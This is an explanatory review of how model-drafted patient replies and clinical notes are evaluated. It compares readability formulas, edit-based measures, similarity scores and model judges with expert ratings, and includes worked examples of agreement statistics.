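# Automatic Text Metrics and Expert Judgement in Evaluating Model-Written Professional Messages

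## The texts, the scores and the expert ratings

Language models, computer programs trained on large collections of text to produce new text, now write first versions of messages that professionals used to write themselves, such as replies to patients, clinical notes and public answers to hateful misinformation. Evaluators mainly judge these texts by running a program that computes a score from the text or by asking members of the profession to read and rate it. The scores cost less than the ratings, but the two do not always agree. This matters most in high-stakes communication, meaning messages that someone writes in a professional role and in which a wrong or ill-judged statement can cause serious harm. A draft is a text that a model writes for a professional to check before sending or filing it.

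### From the patient's message to the reply

Most comparisons of scores and ratings come from medicine, and many concern the patient portal, a secure website where patients write to their clinic. Nearly 90% of US health systems have one, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians at the health system that includes Washington University in St. Louis receive more than 5 million messages a year, by the university's count. Epic, which sells health-record software to hospitals, has therefore built a tool that drafts replies.

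A Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, includes one real case. A patient who had had stomach flu was about to send in a stool sample for a calprotectin test, which looks for bowel inflammation. The model's draft confirmed that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms and recommended waiting that long. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy and agreed about the three weeks, but advised waiting four and added that further cultures might be needed if the value was high.

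In such a case the clinician can send the draft as it stands, edit it, or discard it and open a blank reply. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all replies. Use was lower in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), where 75 professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts. The software there also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots almost always had to edit a draft before sending it.

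Drafts from newer systems need less editing. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, showed six clinicians three drafts for each of 51 real messages without saying which system had written which. The clinicians judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, against roughly 70% of the drafts from two systems in which one model first searched the patient's record and another then wrote the reply. The team excluded messages that depended on information the models could not see, and it measured how much editing clinicians thought a draft needed, not how long they took. Hospitals also use AI drafts for other texts. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses Epic's tool to draft notes that explain test results, which clinicians then review and personalise. Epic reports that more than 55,000 messages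 have been written there with the tool's help, and that it saves nine seconds per result comment.

### What can go wrong

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, distinguish two failures. A clinician may have to rewrite so much that the draft adds work, or may let poor text through to the patient. The second failure is why these messages are called high-stakes.

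The best-known figure on that danger comes from a 2023 simulation at a Boston hospital, reported in *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. An oncologist corrected the cases for realism, and GPT-4 drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies, then edited the drafts until they were fit to send. In 11 of 156 survey responses (7.1%), the doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death.

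Later writers often report this as 7% of drafts, but the figure counts assessments. Two doctors assessed 56 of the drafts and one doctor assessed the other 44, so the 11 assessments could refer to anywhere from six to eleven drafts. GPT-4 is also several generations old and the patients were fictional, so the figure is best read as an early warning. The finding about what caused the harm may stay relevant for longer. The dangerous drafts mostly misjudged how urgent the case was or failed to convey it, and errors of medical knowledge were less often to blame.

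The drafts the doctors edited remained closer to the original drafts than to the doctors' unaided replies, in both length and content. Unaided replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169, and edited drafts 160. Chen and colleagues suspected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

More recent models still give unsafe answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four public chatbots and found 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These answers go straight to the patient, so the figures describe what a model produces without a professional checking it first.

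### Accuracy and appropriateness

A text is accurate if it is true, consistent with the case and leaves out nothing important. It is appropriate if its content, tone and advice suit the recipient, the situation and the professional's role.

A draft message might tell a patient that a biopsy has found cancer, giving the exact diagnosis, the grade and the date of the next appointment in two bare sentences. The message would be accurate and complete, but few doctors would break the news that way. Another draft might answer a patient anxious about a scan kindly, clearly and in just the right tone, but tell her that her next scan is in six months when, according to her record, it is in three.

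The two qualities partly overlap. A reply that suggests rest to someone who needs an ambulance leaves out something important and also doesn't suit the situation, and most of the harm in the Boston simulation was of this kind. Researchers also distinguish the two qualities in different ways. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy as being factually correct, precise and free of errors, and treats appropriateness as related to relevance. Hu and colleagues found studies that used appropriateness to mean a suitable tone together with adequate information. Raters in two studies that report "appropriate" replies may therefore have judged different things.

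The distinction has practical weight, because false statements are only part of what goes wrong. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, had two physicians read 201 drafts that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote in reply to real patients. Among the drafts answering general messages, 56 had a fault in the information they gave. In 34 of those the draft did not address what the patient needed to know. In 21 it misdescribed how the clinic works, and in 11 it was simply wrong. (A draft could have more than one fault.)

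### The automatic measures

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read, usually from the length of its sentences and words. A repetition rate measures how often the same word sequences recur across a collection of texts. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, for example a draft into the reply the clinician sent. A similarity score compares the draft with a reference answer an expert wrote for the same message. A model judge is a language model used to rate a text or to choose between two.

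Readability, repetition and edit distance are surface metrics, which a program computes from the form of the text without checking its content. When discussing readability formulas in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note that a readable passage can still be wrong. Similarity scores come closer to measuring meaning, but some also miss a great deal. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn that scores built on numerical representations of meaning may treat a sentence and its opposite as similar. For example, "stop the tablets" and "do not stop the tablets" are opposite instructions but share most of their words and their subject.

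Perhaps for this reason, people still do most of the judging. All 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed used human ratings, and only six added measures such as readability formulas or similarity scores. To learn whether a score could replace the ratings, researchers need to measure how well the two agree.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For scores x and ratings y with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

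r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. A high correlation does not mean that the numbers coincide. If one doctor rates three replies 3, 4 and 5 and another rates them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same rating. For a metric this hardly matters, since its scale is arbitrary anyway. For two raters using the same scale it matters a lot, and McKinney and colleagues recommend reporting correlation and agreement separately.

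Kendall's tau measures how closely two orderings agree, regardless of the size of the scores. Suppose experts rank four drafting systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a metric ranks them A, B, D, C. The two rankings order five of the six possible pairs the same way and differ only on C and D. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. It ranges from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones.

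Some papers, including *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), also report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric scores the better text higher. In the example that is five out of six, or 83%. When there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) compared metrics with human judgements of 28 systems that answered patients' questions about a hospital stay. The best metric for whether the replies answered the question reached a tau of 0.56, so it ordered roughly 78% of the pairs as the human raters did.

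Tau is not very informative when only a few systems are compared. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings have a tau of 0.67 or higher with the experts' ranking, so a metric that ranked the systems at random would score that well one time in six.

Cohen's kappa deals with raters who sort texts into categories, and it corrects for agreement by luck. Take two clinicians who each decide whether 100 replies are fit to send:

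| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree on 80 of the 100 replies. Each accepts 80% of the replies, and two people accepting 80% at random would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If the clinicians had both accepted 40 replies, both rejected 40 and disagreed on 20, 10 each way, they would still have agreed on 80%, but the agreement expected by chance would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.6.

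The correction can look like pedantry until one looks at the rejected replies. Of the 20 that A would stop, B would send 10. Where most drafts are acceptable and a few are dangerous, raw agreement mostly reflects the easy cases. Soni and Demner-Fushman's data have this shape. Their raters agreed 76.5% of the time on whether a reply used the evidence in the patient's record, but about 83% of all labels were "yes", and the chance-corrected figure was 0.222. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

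Weighted kappa is the appropriate measure of agreement for ratings from 1 to 5 because it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of drafts, the clinicians' weighted kappa averaged 0.61 for empathy but only 0.25 for correctness, the quality they agreed on least and the one where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

### Single replies and whole systems

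System-level agreement is agreement between a metric and experts about which drafting system is better on average, which is what a hospital wants to know when choosing between two. Item-level agreement is about a single draft, such as whether the one on a clinician's screen is safe.

The calculations for item-level and system-level agreement differ only in when the averaging happens. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which use a correlation such as Pearson's. Suppose several systems each answer n messages. Item-level agreement is the average of n correlations, one per message, between the metric's scores and the human ratings of the systems' answers. System-level agreement is a single correlation between the systems' average scores and their average ratings over all n messages. Researchers also measure item-level agreement by correlating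 scores and ratings over many texts from a single system.

A metric usually looks better at the system level because averaging cancels random error. Suppose that each of system A's replies is 0.3 points better than system B's reply to the same message, and that a metric measures quality with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one point. On a single message, the metric will score A's reply higher about 58% of the time. Averaging over 100 messages cuts the standard deviation of the error to a tenth, so the metric will put A ahead about 98% of the time, even though it is no more accurate on any single reply.

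Published results mostly show a gap between automatic scores and human ratings. Soni and Demner-Fushman found closer agreement on systems than on individual judgements. In *References Matter* (2025), automatic scores for summaries had a weak relation or none to human ratings of single texts. They generally did better on systems in an older collection, though many system-level correlations were still weak to moderate when there were few reference texts. Outside medicine, *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) covers eight models translating passages of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Passages with similar automatic scores often received noticeably different human ratings, and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, had almost no relation to the human ranking of the systems.

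A metric can also have high item-level agreement with expert ratings within each system and still rank the systems wrongly. For example, it might add half a point to every reply from system C because C tends to write short sentences, which the metric scores highly. Averaging over more messages reduces random error but does not remove this constant bias.

Better drafts make both tasks harder for a metric. Oliva and colleagues describe earlier work in which scores based on shared words could identify poor systems but did not reliably separate middling texts from good ones. *References Matter* reports lower item-level correlations for summaries by recent language models than for summaries by older systems.

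## Four views on who or what should judge

Researchers hold four main views on what to trust when an automatic score and an expert disagree about a draft. Some trust a good automatic score as long as the aim is to rank systems. Others hold that only a qualified reader can judge accuracy and appropriateness. A third group follows a practice that began in machine translation and relies on the corrections professionals make. A newer group has a language model judge drafts by criteria people set. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and nearly all call human judgement the gold standard. They differ on how much of it evaluators can replace, and with what.

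### Automatic scores for ranking systems

Soni and Demner-Fushman, of the US National Library of Medicine, start from the problem that new models appear faster than experts can rate them. In their own study, three medical students each judged the answers of 28 systems to 100 patient questions, which required 8,400 judgements for each quality they rated. A 29th system would have required another 300 per quality. With a similarity score, clinicians write one short reference answer per question, and a program can then compare the answers of any number of systems, including future ones, with the same 100 reference answers.

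A program also gives the same text the same score every time, and does so immediately. Soni and Demner-Fushman argue that a field improves what it can measure. They point to public test collections that let developers quickly build, measure and correct a system, a cycle that expert review slows down. In medicine, many of those tests were multiple-choice exams, which are easy to mark, but a model can do well on them by picking up patterns in the format. This has led to interest in an easily computed score for free text.

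Soni and Demner-Fushman limit their claim to rankings. They concede that the scores are less reliable for single answers, and that a score which suits one quality may fail on another. When the program compared replies with sentences from the patient's record instead of a clinician's answer, its scores mostly stopped matching the raters' judgements of whether the reply answered the question. So the method still depends on clinicians to write the reference answers, though they do this only once, beforehand.

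One of their findings weakens the argument from cost. When experts rated whether a reply answered the question, one rating per reply produced almost the same ranking of systems as three. Expert rating may therefore cost about a third as much as it seems to, at least for ranking systems.

Companies that sell drafting software already use scores this way. At Nabla, whose product drafts clinical notes from recorded visits, developers run automatic tests on notes from about 400 real visits and get results within minutes, according to the company's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* (2024). Before a major release, however, medical scribes compare notes from the old and new versions side by side. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes much the same process at Nabla's competitor Abridge, where the clinicians comparing notes do not know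 which version produced which.

### Qualified readers

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, completed his doctorate on computer-generated text in 1990 and has long criticised how his field evaluates it. In a lecture on experimental design, Reiter (2024) says that measuring a medical application's readability instead of its accuracy is an example of measuring the wrong thing. Accuracy matters far more, though it is much harder to measure and may require doctors to assess.

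Better models have strengthened his case. Reiter notes in *NLG Evaluation* (2026) that language models almost always write fluent, readable text, so readability scores are less useful than they once were for telling which draft is better. (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by computer.) Comparison with a reference answer also becomes less useful if a draft can be better than what a clinician would write, because its distance from the clinician's version no longer measures its faults. For example, a draft would lose marks for adding a correct warning that a hurried doctor left out.

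Reiter also objects to averages. He considers a medical model unacceptable if 0.1% of its output is harmful, even if the other 99.9% is good. Suppose 999 replies score 4 out of 5 and one dangerous reply scores 0. The average is 3.996, so close to 4 that nobody would notice the dangerous reply. At that rate, a model that drafted every reply at a health system with 5 million patient messages a year, like Washington University's, would produce 5,000 harmful drafts a year.

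This argument applies to expert judgement as well as to metrics. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a reader who never missed a harmful reply would have to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). No panel of doctors will do that for each new model. Reiter proposes searching deliberately for failures, in unusual cases and under attack, and monitoring systems once they are in use.

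He also says that rating scales from 1 to 5 seem to work less well on good text whose remaining problems are subtle, and that paid online raters may quietly pass the job to a chatbot. He reports that more evaluators now ask knowledgeable people to mark the specific errors in a text. McKinney and colleagues recommend structured scoring forms. Experts often settle on these forms through the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive rounds of questions until its views converge. With a fixed form, researchers can at least measure how well the raters agree. McKinney and colleagues also warn that scores based on numerical representations of meaning can be insensitive to numbers and names, which in a message to a patient may be the dose and the drug.

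Reiter accepts metrics under certain conditions. In the lecture *Automatic Evaluation*, he says they work better for judging readability than accuracy, simple texts than long and complicated ones, and a system's average quality than a single text. Before relying on a metric, he wants it to have a correlation of at least 0.85 with a careful measurement of the quality in question, and he says the usual figure is a lot lower. When he uses a metric, he tries to add a good human evaluation, even a small one, and to find out why when the two disagree.

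Reiter's *Human Evaluation* (2024) calls a poor human evaluation meaningless, and careless ratings can make a sound metric look bad. McKinney and colleagues add that expert review is difficult to scale and that experts may not reach consensus.

Even careful expert reading may miss what happens when people use the text. Reiter cites a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) as an example. Models handled health questions well when given a written scenario, but much worse when members of the public described the same problem in their own confused way. In *Future of NLG evaluation* (2026), Reiter therefore wants trials that measure whether a system helps its users, alongside close qualitative study of a few cases.

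### The professional's correction

Translators have long corrected machine output before anyone publishes it, and the amount of correction is an obvious measure of how bad the output was. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, turned this into a score. They wanted something less laborious than human rating and less dependent on encoded knowledge than the automatic methods that tried to compare meanings. A person corrects the machine's text, and a program counts the changes:

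HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moved phrases) / words in the corrected version

HTER stands for human-targeted translation edit rate. If a draft reads "Your next scan is in six months" and the clinician changes "six" to "three", there is one substitution in seven words, and HTER is 1/7, or 0.14. Because the corrected version starts from the draft, a legitimate choice of words counts as an error only if the corrector changes it. A comparison with an independently written reference would count the same wording as an error. Snover and colleagues found that HTER agreed with a human judgement at least as well as a second human judgement did.

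Researchers in text generation had counted corrections a year earlier. Sripada, Reiter and Hawizy (2005), in *Evaluating an NLG System Using Post-Editing*, used the frequency and type of corrections to evaluate a program that wrote weather forecasts. (This is the same Reiter, so counting corrections and insisting on expert readers are evidently compatible.)

Judging drafts by clinicians' edits appeals to hospitals. A clinician who corrects a draft is exercising expert judgement on a real case, with the patient's record open and responsibility for what goes out. That is a better setting than a rating exercise with fictional patients, and it takes no extra work, because the clinician had to check the draft anyway. Oberst and colleagues call this feedback inherently scalable for that reason, and Nabla's report describes the number of edits as "an excellent passive indicator of quality". Nabla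 also counts the characters added and removed, to tell light edits from deep ones.

Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, gives one supplier's formula, from a trial at the University of California, Davis:

share retained = 1 − (word-level edits / words in the final note)

The share retained is one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the finished note, so a 200-word note that took 18 edits scores 91%. A doctor who cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else has made 200 edits, which gives a score of minus 100%. The supplier may cap the figure at zero, but either way a draft that is only too long can score about as badly as one that is wrong.

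Seegmiller and colleagues, at Dartmouth, wanted to estimate, before anyone uses a system, how much clinicians would correct its drafts. They split a clinician's own reply to the same message into sentences and use a model judge to look for each sentence's content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counts as something the clinician would add, and anything left over in the draft counts as something to delete. They use one clinician's reply as the standard instead of a scoring form because they want to know how much a particular person would have to change. In a separate, looser comparison, they check only whether the draft does the same kinds of thing as the reply, such as showing empathy, asking about symptoms or telling the patient what to do if matters get worse.

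They acknowledge that the method measures the work of editing rather than the quality of the reply, and that no clinician actually edited these drafts. Clinicians also differ so much that a colleague's reply, used as a draft, would need about as much editing as the best model's draft.

Other concessions come from the suppliers' side. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits to notes drafted by an AI scribe. Oberst and Lipton, two of the three people who wrote Abridge's account of its evaluation, also co-wrote this paper. The paper estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model could not have got right from its input, for example because the clinician knew of a test result never mentioned in the recording. Other edits were matters of personal taste, such as bullet points instead of prose. The paper sorts edits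 by whether they change clinical content, whether the model's input supports them and whether they reflect one clinician's preferences. These distinctions are meant to help choose edits for training models, but they matter equally to anyone who counts edits as faults.

At Davis, physicians rated the errors in a sample of notes, and the supplier's figure served only as a secondary indicator. Taylor recommends watching for both unedited and heavily edited notes, since a change in either may show that physicians are checking less carefully. When the figure is used this way, a rising share of retained text could be a bad sign.

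### A model judge with people's criteria

A model judge may be able to assess meaning at close to the price of a metric. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) argue for model judges in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, using summaries of scientific papers for the general public. One summary uses the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and immediately explains it as a very serious lung disease. Readers found the text fairly easy, but most readability formulas put it at college level or above, probably because of its technical words. A formula can't detect that the writer explained a term or said why the research matters. A language model can take both into account, and the most effective instruction was to ignore the formulas and use its own judgement. In their tests, the models agreed with readers better than any formula did.

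Nabla's developers use a language model to judge accuracy. People decide what to check, and the model does the repetitive reading. A first pass splits a note into single facts, so that "Patient is currently on Metformin for his diabetes" becomes three: the patient takes metformin, he has diabetes, and the metformin is for his diabetes. The model then checks whether each fact follows from the transcript and the patient's record. Other tests check whether the note contains a particular piece of information.

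It is harder to know which criteria matter. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, propose to learn them from fewer than 100 human responses, which may be no more than a thumbs up or down. Their program has a language model write candidate criteria, each of which becomes a model judge, and adds suitable measures from a collection of 48 existing ones. It then weights them all to match the human responses by a method called partial least squares. If X is a table with a row for each text and a column for each measure, and y is the list of human ratings, the method looks for the weights w that maximise

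cov(Xw, y)², with the weights scaled so that their squares sum to 1

The method looks for the combined score that varies most closely with the ratings. It can handle more measures than rated texts, and measures that largely duplicate one another, both of which are likely here. To check the result, the team deliberately made some texts worse to see whether the score fell, and reworded others to see whether it stayed the same. Developers of a metric for clinical messages could use the same test, for instance by changing a dose.

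The weights are only as good as the ratings behind them. In most of Ryan and colleagues' five main tests, which covered simplified sentences, chatbot answers, product descriptions, code and travel plans, their method matched people's ratings better than a plain model judge did. They name clinical notes as a possible use but did not test them, and they concede that model judges may not follow a scoring guide strictly. Cachola and colleagues tested ease of reading, not truth, and still regard human evaluation as the standard.

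Soni and Demner-Fushman report mixed results for model judges in healthcare, and Reiter complains that many researchers use them without checking that they work for the task. McKinney and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep the same judge throughout a study, have people review a sample, and choose a judge from a different family of models than the one under test, because models can prefer their own family's output. They also suggest comparing the judge's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other.

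### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on questions that evidence can answer, at least in part:

- Do surface scores track clarity or truth? Reiter expects metrics to do better on readability than on accuracy, while Cachola and colleagues doubt that the usual formulas measure readability either. Even a formula that measured clarity well would be a guide to accuracy only if unclear drafts were also more often wrong, and fluent models make that less likely.

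- Does an edit mark an error? Those who count corrections need most edits to remove faults and most faults to provoke an edit. Added information and personal style undermine the former, and automation bias the latter. There is also the matter of weight, since changing "six months" to "three months" counts as one word, and so does changing "Hi" to "Hello".

- Are experts reliable enough to be the standard? Researchers validate metrics and model judges against expert ratings, so any weakness in the ratings spreads to everything else. Low agreement is ambiguous, however. Better instructions can cure careless rating, but they cannot cure a real difference between two good doctors about what to tell a patient, and in that case it may be a mistake to look for a single right score.

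- Do reference answers or model judges close the gap between form and meaning? A reference answer brings in a clinician's knowledge, but it represents one acceptable reply among many. A model judge can do without one, though it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the draft. Success at ranking systems would satisfy Soni and Demner-Fushman. Reiter would want to know whether the method catches the rare reply that could hurt someone.

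## Readability formulas against judgements of clarity and accuracy

To find out what readability formulas measure, researchers have compared their scores with readers' ratings of clarity and, in medicine, with ratings of accuracy.

### How the formulas work

Rudolf Flesch, who campaigned for plain English in the United States, published his Reading Ease formula in the 1940s. It uses only the average length of the sentences and the average length of the words:

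Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means an easier text. People usually read it as a scale from 0 to 100, though the formula has no limit at either end. In 1975 the psychologist J. Peter Kincaid and his team used the same two averages to estimate the American school grade a reader would need:

Grade Level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

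Kincaid and colleagues developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade level for the US Navy, which wanted to know whether enlisted sailors would understand its training manuals. A score of 8 corresponds to US grade 8, when readers are aged 13 or 14.

Suppose a clinic sends this message: "Take one tablet twice a day. Call us if the pain gets worse." It has 13 words, 2 sentences and 14 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6.5 + 11.8 × 1.077 − 15.59, or about −0.3. Its Reading Ease is 109. Scores like these only mean that the text is easier than the scales allow for. Changing "one tablet" to "ten tablets" would make the patient take ten times the dose, but neither score would change because the word, sentence and syllable counts stay the same. Starting the second sentence with "Do not call us" moves the grade only to −0.1. Naming the drug would make the message safer, but writing "one paracetamol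 tablet" raises the grade to 3.2.

Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall, who wanted to grade school texts, took a different approach in 1948. Their formula replaces the syllable count with a list of about 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know, and treats any word not on the list as difficult:

Score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words / sentences)

The Dale–Chall formula counts words as difficult if they are not on its list of familiar words, and adds 3.6365 to the score if more than 5% of the words are difficult. It often agrees with Flesch–Kincaid, which counts syllables, because rare words tend to be long, but medicine has plenty of exceptions. "Stent" has one syllable, so it lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade of most texts, while Dale–Chall counts it as difficult. Neither formula detects an overdose caused by writing "ten" instead of "one", since both words have one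 syllable and are on the Dale–Chall list.

### Do the scores match what readers find clear?

Cachola and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed 18 papers on plain-language summaries and found that Flesch–Kincaid was the most popular measure of readability. They then compared eight formulas with people's ratings. August and colleagues had already collected 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers, some by experts and some by the early language model GPT-3, and had asked readers to rate how easy each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. Cachola and colleagues correlated the average ratings with the formulas' scores, and with the ratings of five language models acting as judges. In these results a positive number always means agreement with the readers:

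| Measure | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Coleman–Liau (letters per word, sentences per 100 words) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Model judge with the highest Pearson correlation (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.08 means that Flesch–Kincaid picked the easier of two summaries about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Dale–Chall did so 62% of the time. The two Flesch formulas use identical counts, so the gap between them must come from the weights. Flesch–Kincaid gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight, relative to word length, as Reading Ease does. Sentence length was evidently a poor guide to which of these summaries was easier.

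With only 60 summaries, all these figures are rough. By the usual approximation, the 95% intervals are about −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch–Kincaid, 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale–Chall and 0.36 to 0.71 for the best judge. The best judge therefore seems clearly better than Flesch–Kincaid, but its lead over Dale–Chall is less certain. The team also tried three sets of instructions for the judges and reported the most successful, which slightly inflates the judges' results. Even a correlation of 0.56 leaves about two thirds of the variation in readers' ratings unexplained.

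Cachola and colleagues compare two texts that show how Flesch–Kincaid goes wrong. One, written for children, describes an attempt to generate electricity from artificial leaves that jiggle in the wind. The formula puts it at grade 16.5, the level of a university graduate, probably because of words such as "harvesting" and "electricity". The other, a research abstract about measuring a bile acid in the blood of patients with jaundice, gets grade 10. It is full of unexplained abbreviations, which the formula counts as short words. The problem also affects whole collections. Flesch–Kincaid ranked a set of computer science abstracts as the second most readable of ten collections, while the model judge ranked it as the least readable.

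Cachola and colleagues think part of the trouble is a difference in definition. Most of the formulas estimate the years of schooling a text requires, whereas writers of plain-language summaries want an adult without specialist knowledge to grasp the main points. They advise researchers who study such summaries to drop Flesch–Kincaid and use Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau alongside a model judge. They limit the advice to English summaries of scientific articles and say it may not hold for clinical notes.

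Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, tested a wider range of texts. They compared formulas, simple counts and six measures based on language models with the labels in five collections. The table gives the absolute value of Kendall's tau for four of the measures. "Difficult words" is the number of difficult words in a text, and the model judge rated each text from 0 to 100.

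| Texts | What the labels record | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Dale–Chall | Difficult words | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | Level the writer intended | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 literary and factual excerpts | Readers' comparisons of pairs | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 897 GPT-4 answers to "why" questions | School level readers chose | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
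| 117 answers to "why" questions that people compiled | School level readers chose | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 2,295 school science explanations | Grade the text was meant for | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The model judge did best on all five collections, though on the science explanations it barely beat counting difficult words. In four of the five, at least one simple count matched or beat the popular formulas, so the formulas' weights add little. But the formulas did better here than in the Johns Hopkins study, and Flesch–Kincaid reached 0.58 on the fourth collection, so its performance depends heavily on the kind of text.

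The two studies overlap, since the summaries in the first row come from the same research by August and colleagues. The labels in the first and last rows also record the text's intended audience, and readers might not have agreed with them. One language model that its developers had trained specifically to rate readability had the worst average rank of all the measures. Belem and colleagues suspect that it gave nearly every text the same score because nearly all of them were clear and grammatical.

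Two members of the team sorted the reasons people gave for their labels on 90 of the GPT-4 answers. Vocabulary, which Dale–Chall tries to capture, came up most often. But readers also called a text elementary because it used examples or analogies, and advanced because schools teach the topic late. Counting words or syllables captures neither reason. In health messages, tone matters as well. İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, give the example of a vaccine leaflet that contains no jargon but puts readers off because it is cold or bossy.

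Messages to patients are also hard to score because they are short. Martini, Schluessel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, warn that the Flesch formulas may be unstable on texts of fewer than about 100 words. In the Boston simulation, doctors' unaided replies averaged 34 words. In a six-word message, one extra syllable lowers the Reading Ease score by 14 points. In a German study of clinic chats, *Language complexity of patient-physician chat communication on hypertension control*, the clinics' own messages averaged 92.6 on a German version of the Flesch index, which is very easy. An automatic six-word notice telling patients that a new medication plan had been uploaded scored 27.75, which counts as very difficult. Its German words for "medication plan" and "uploaded" are long, but few patients would have struggled with it.

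### What the formulas are good for

The formulas still have real advantages. Anyone can check a score by hand, and scoring even a very large collection takes very little computation. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, ran seven formulas on 178,105 model-written summaries of biomedical papers. On every formula, the summaries from all five models were harder to read than those by human researchers. They were also harder than the original abstracts, except that Dale–Chall rated one model's summaries as very slightly easier. No reader rated these summaries, but the agreement among seven formulas makes it unlikely that the finding is a quirk of one. İlgen and Hattab, who are otherwise critical, accept that surface measures work for comparing systems but insist that they give no direct evidence that a text is clear or usable.

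The formulas also match the way health organisations set their targets. Guidelines commonly recommend writing for patients at or below a sixth-grade level, and a formula shows roughly how far off a text is. *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults* used a target of grades 6 to 8, and all three language models wrote at grade 10 or 11. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), six leading models answered questions about a disease in which bone in the hip dies. The most readable model in English had a median grade of 11.9, nearly six grades above the recommended level. That gap is worth acting on even if the formula is crude, and a clinic could not work out its size from a judge's mark of 3 out of 5.

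The exact grade is less reliable than the gap. In the Johns Hopkins study, readers found the lung-disease summary fairly easy, but one formula rated it at a ninth-grade level and another rated it beyond a university degree.

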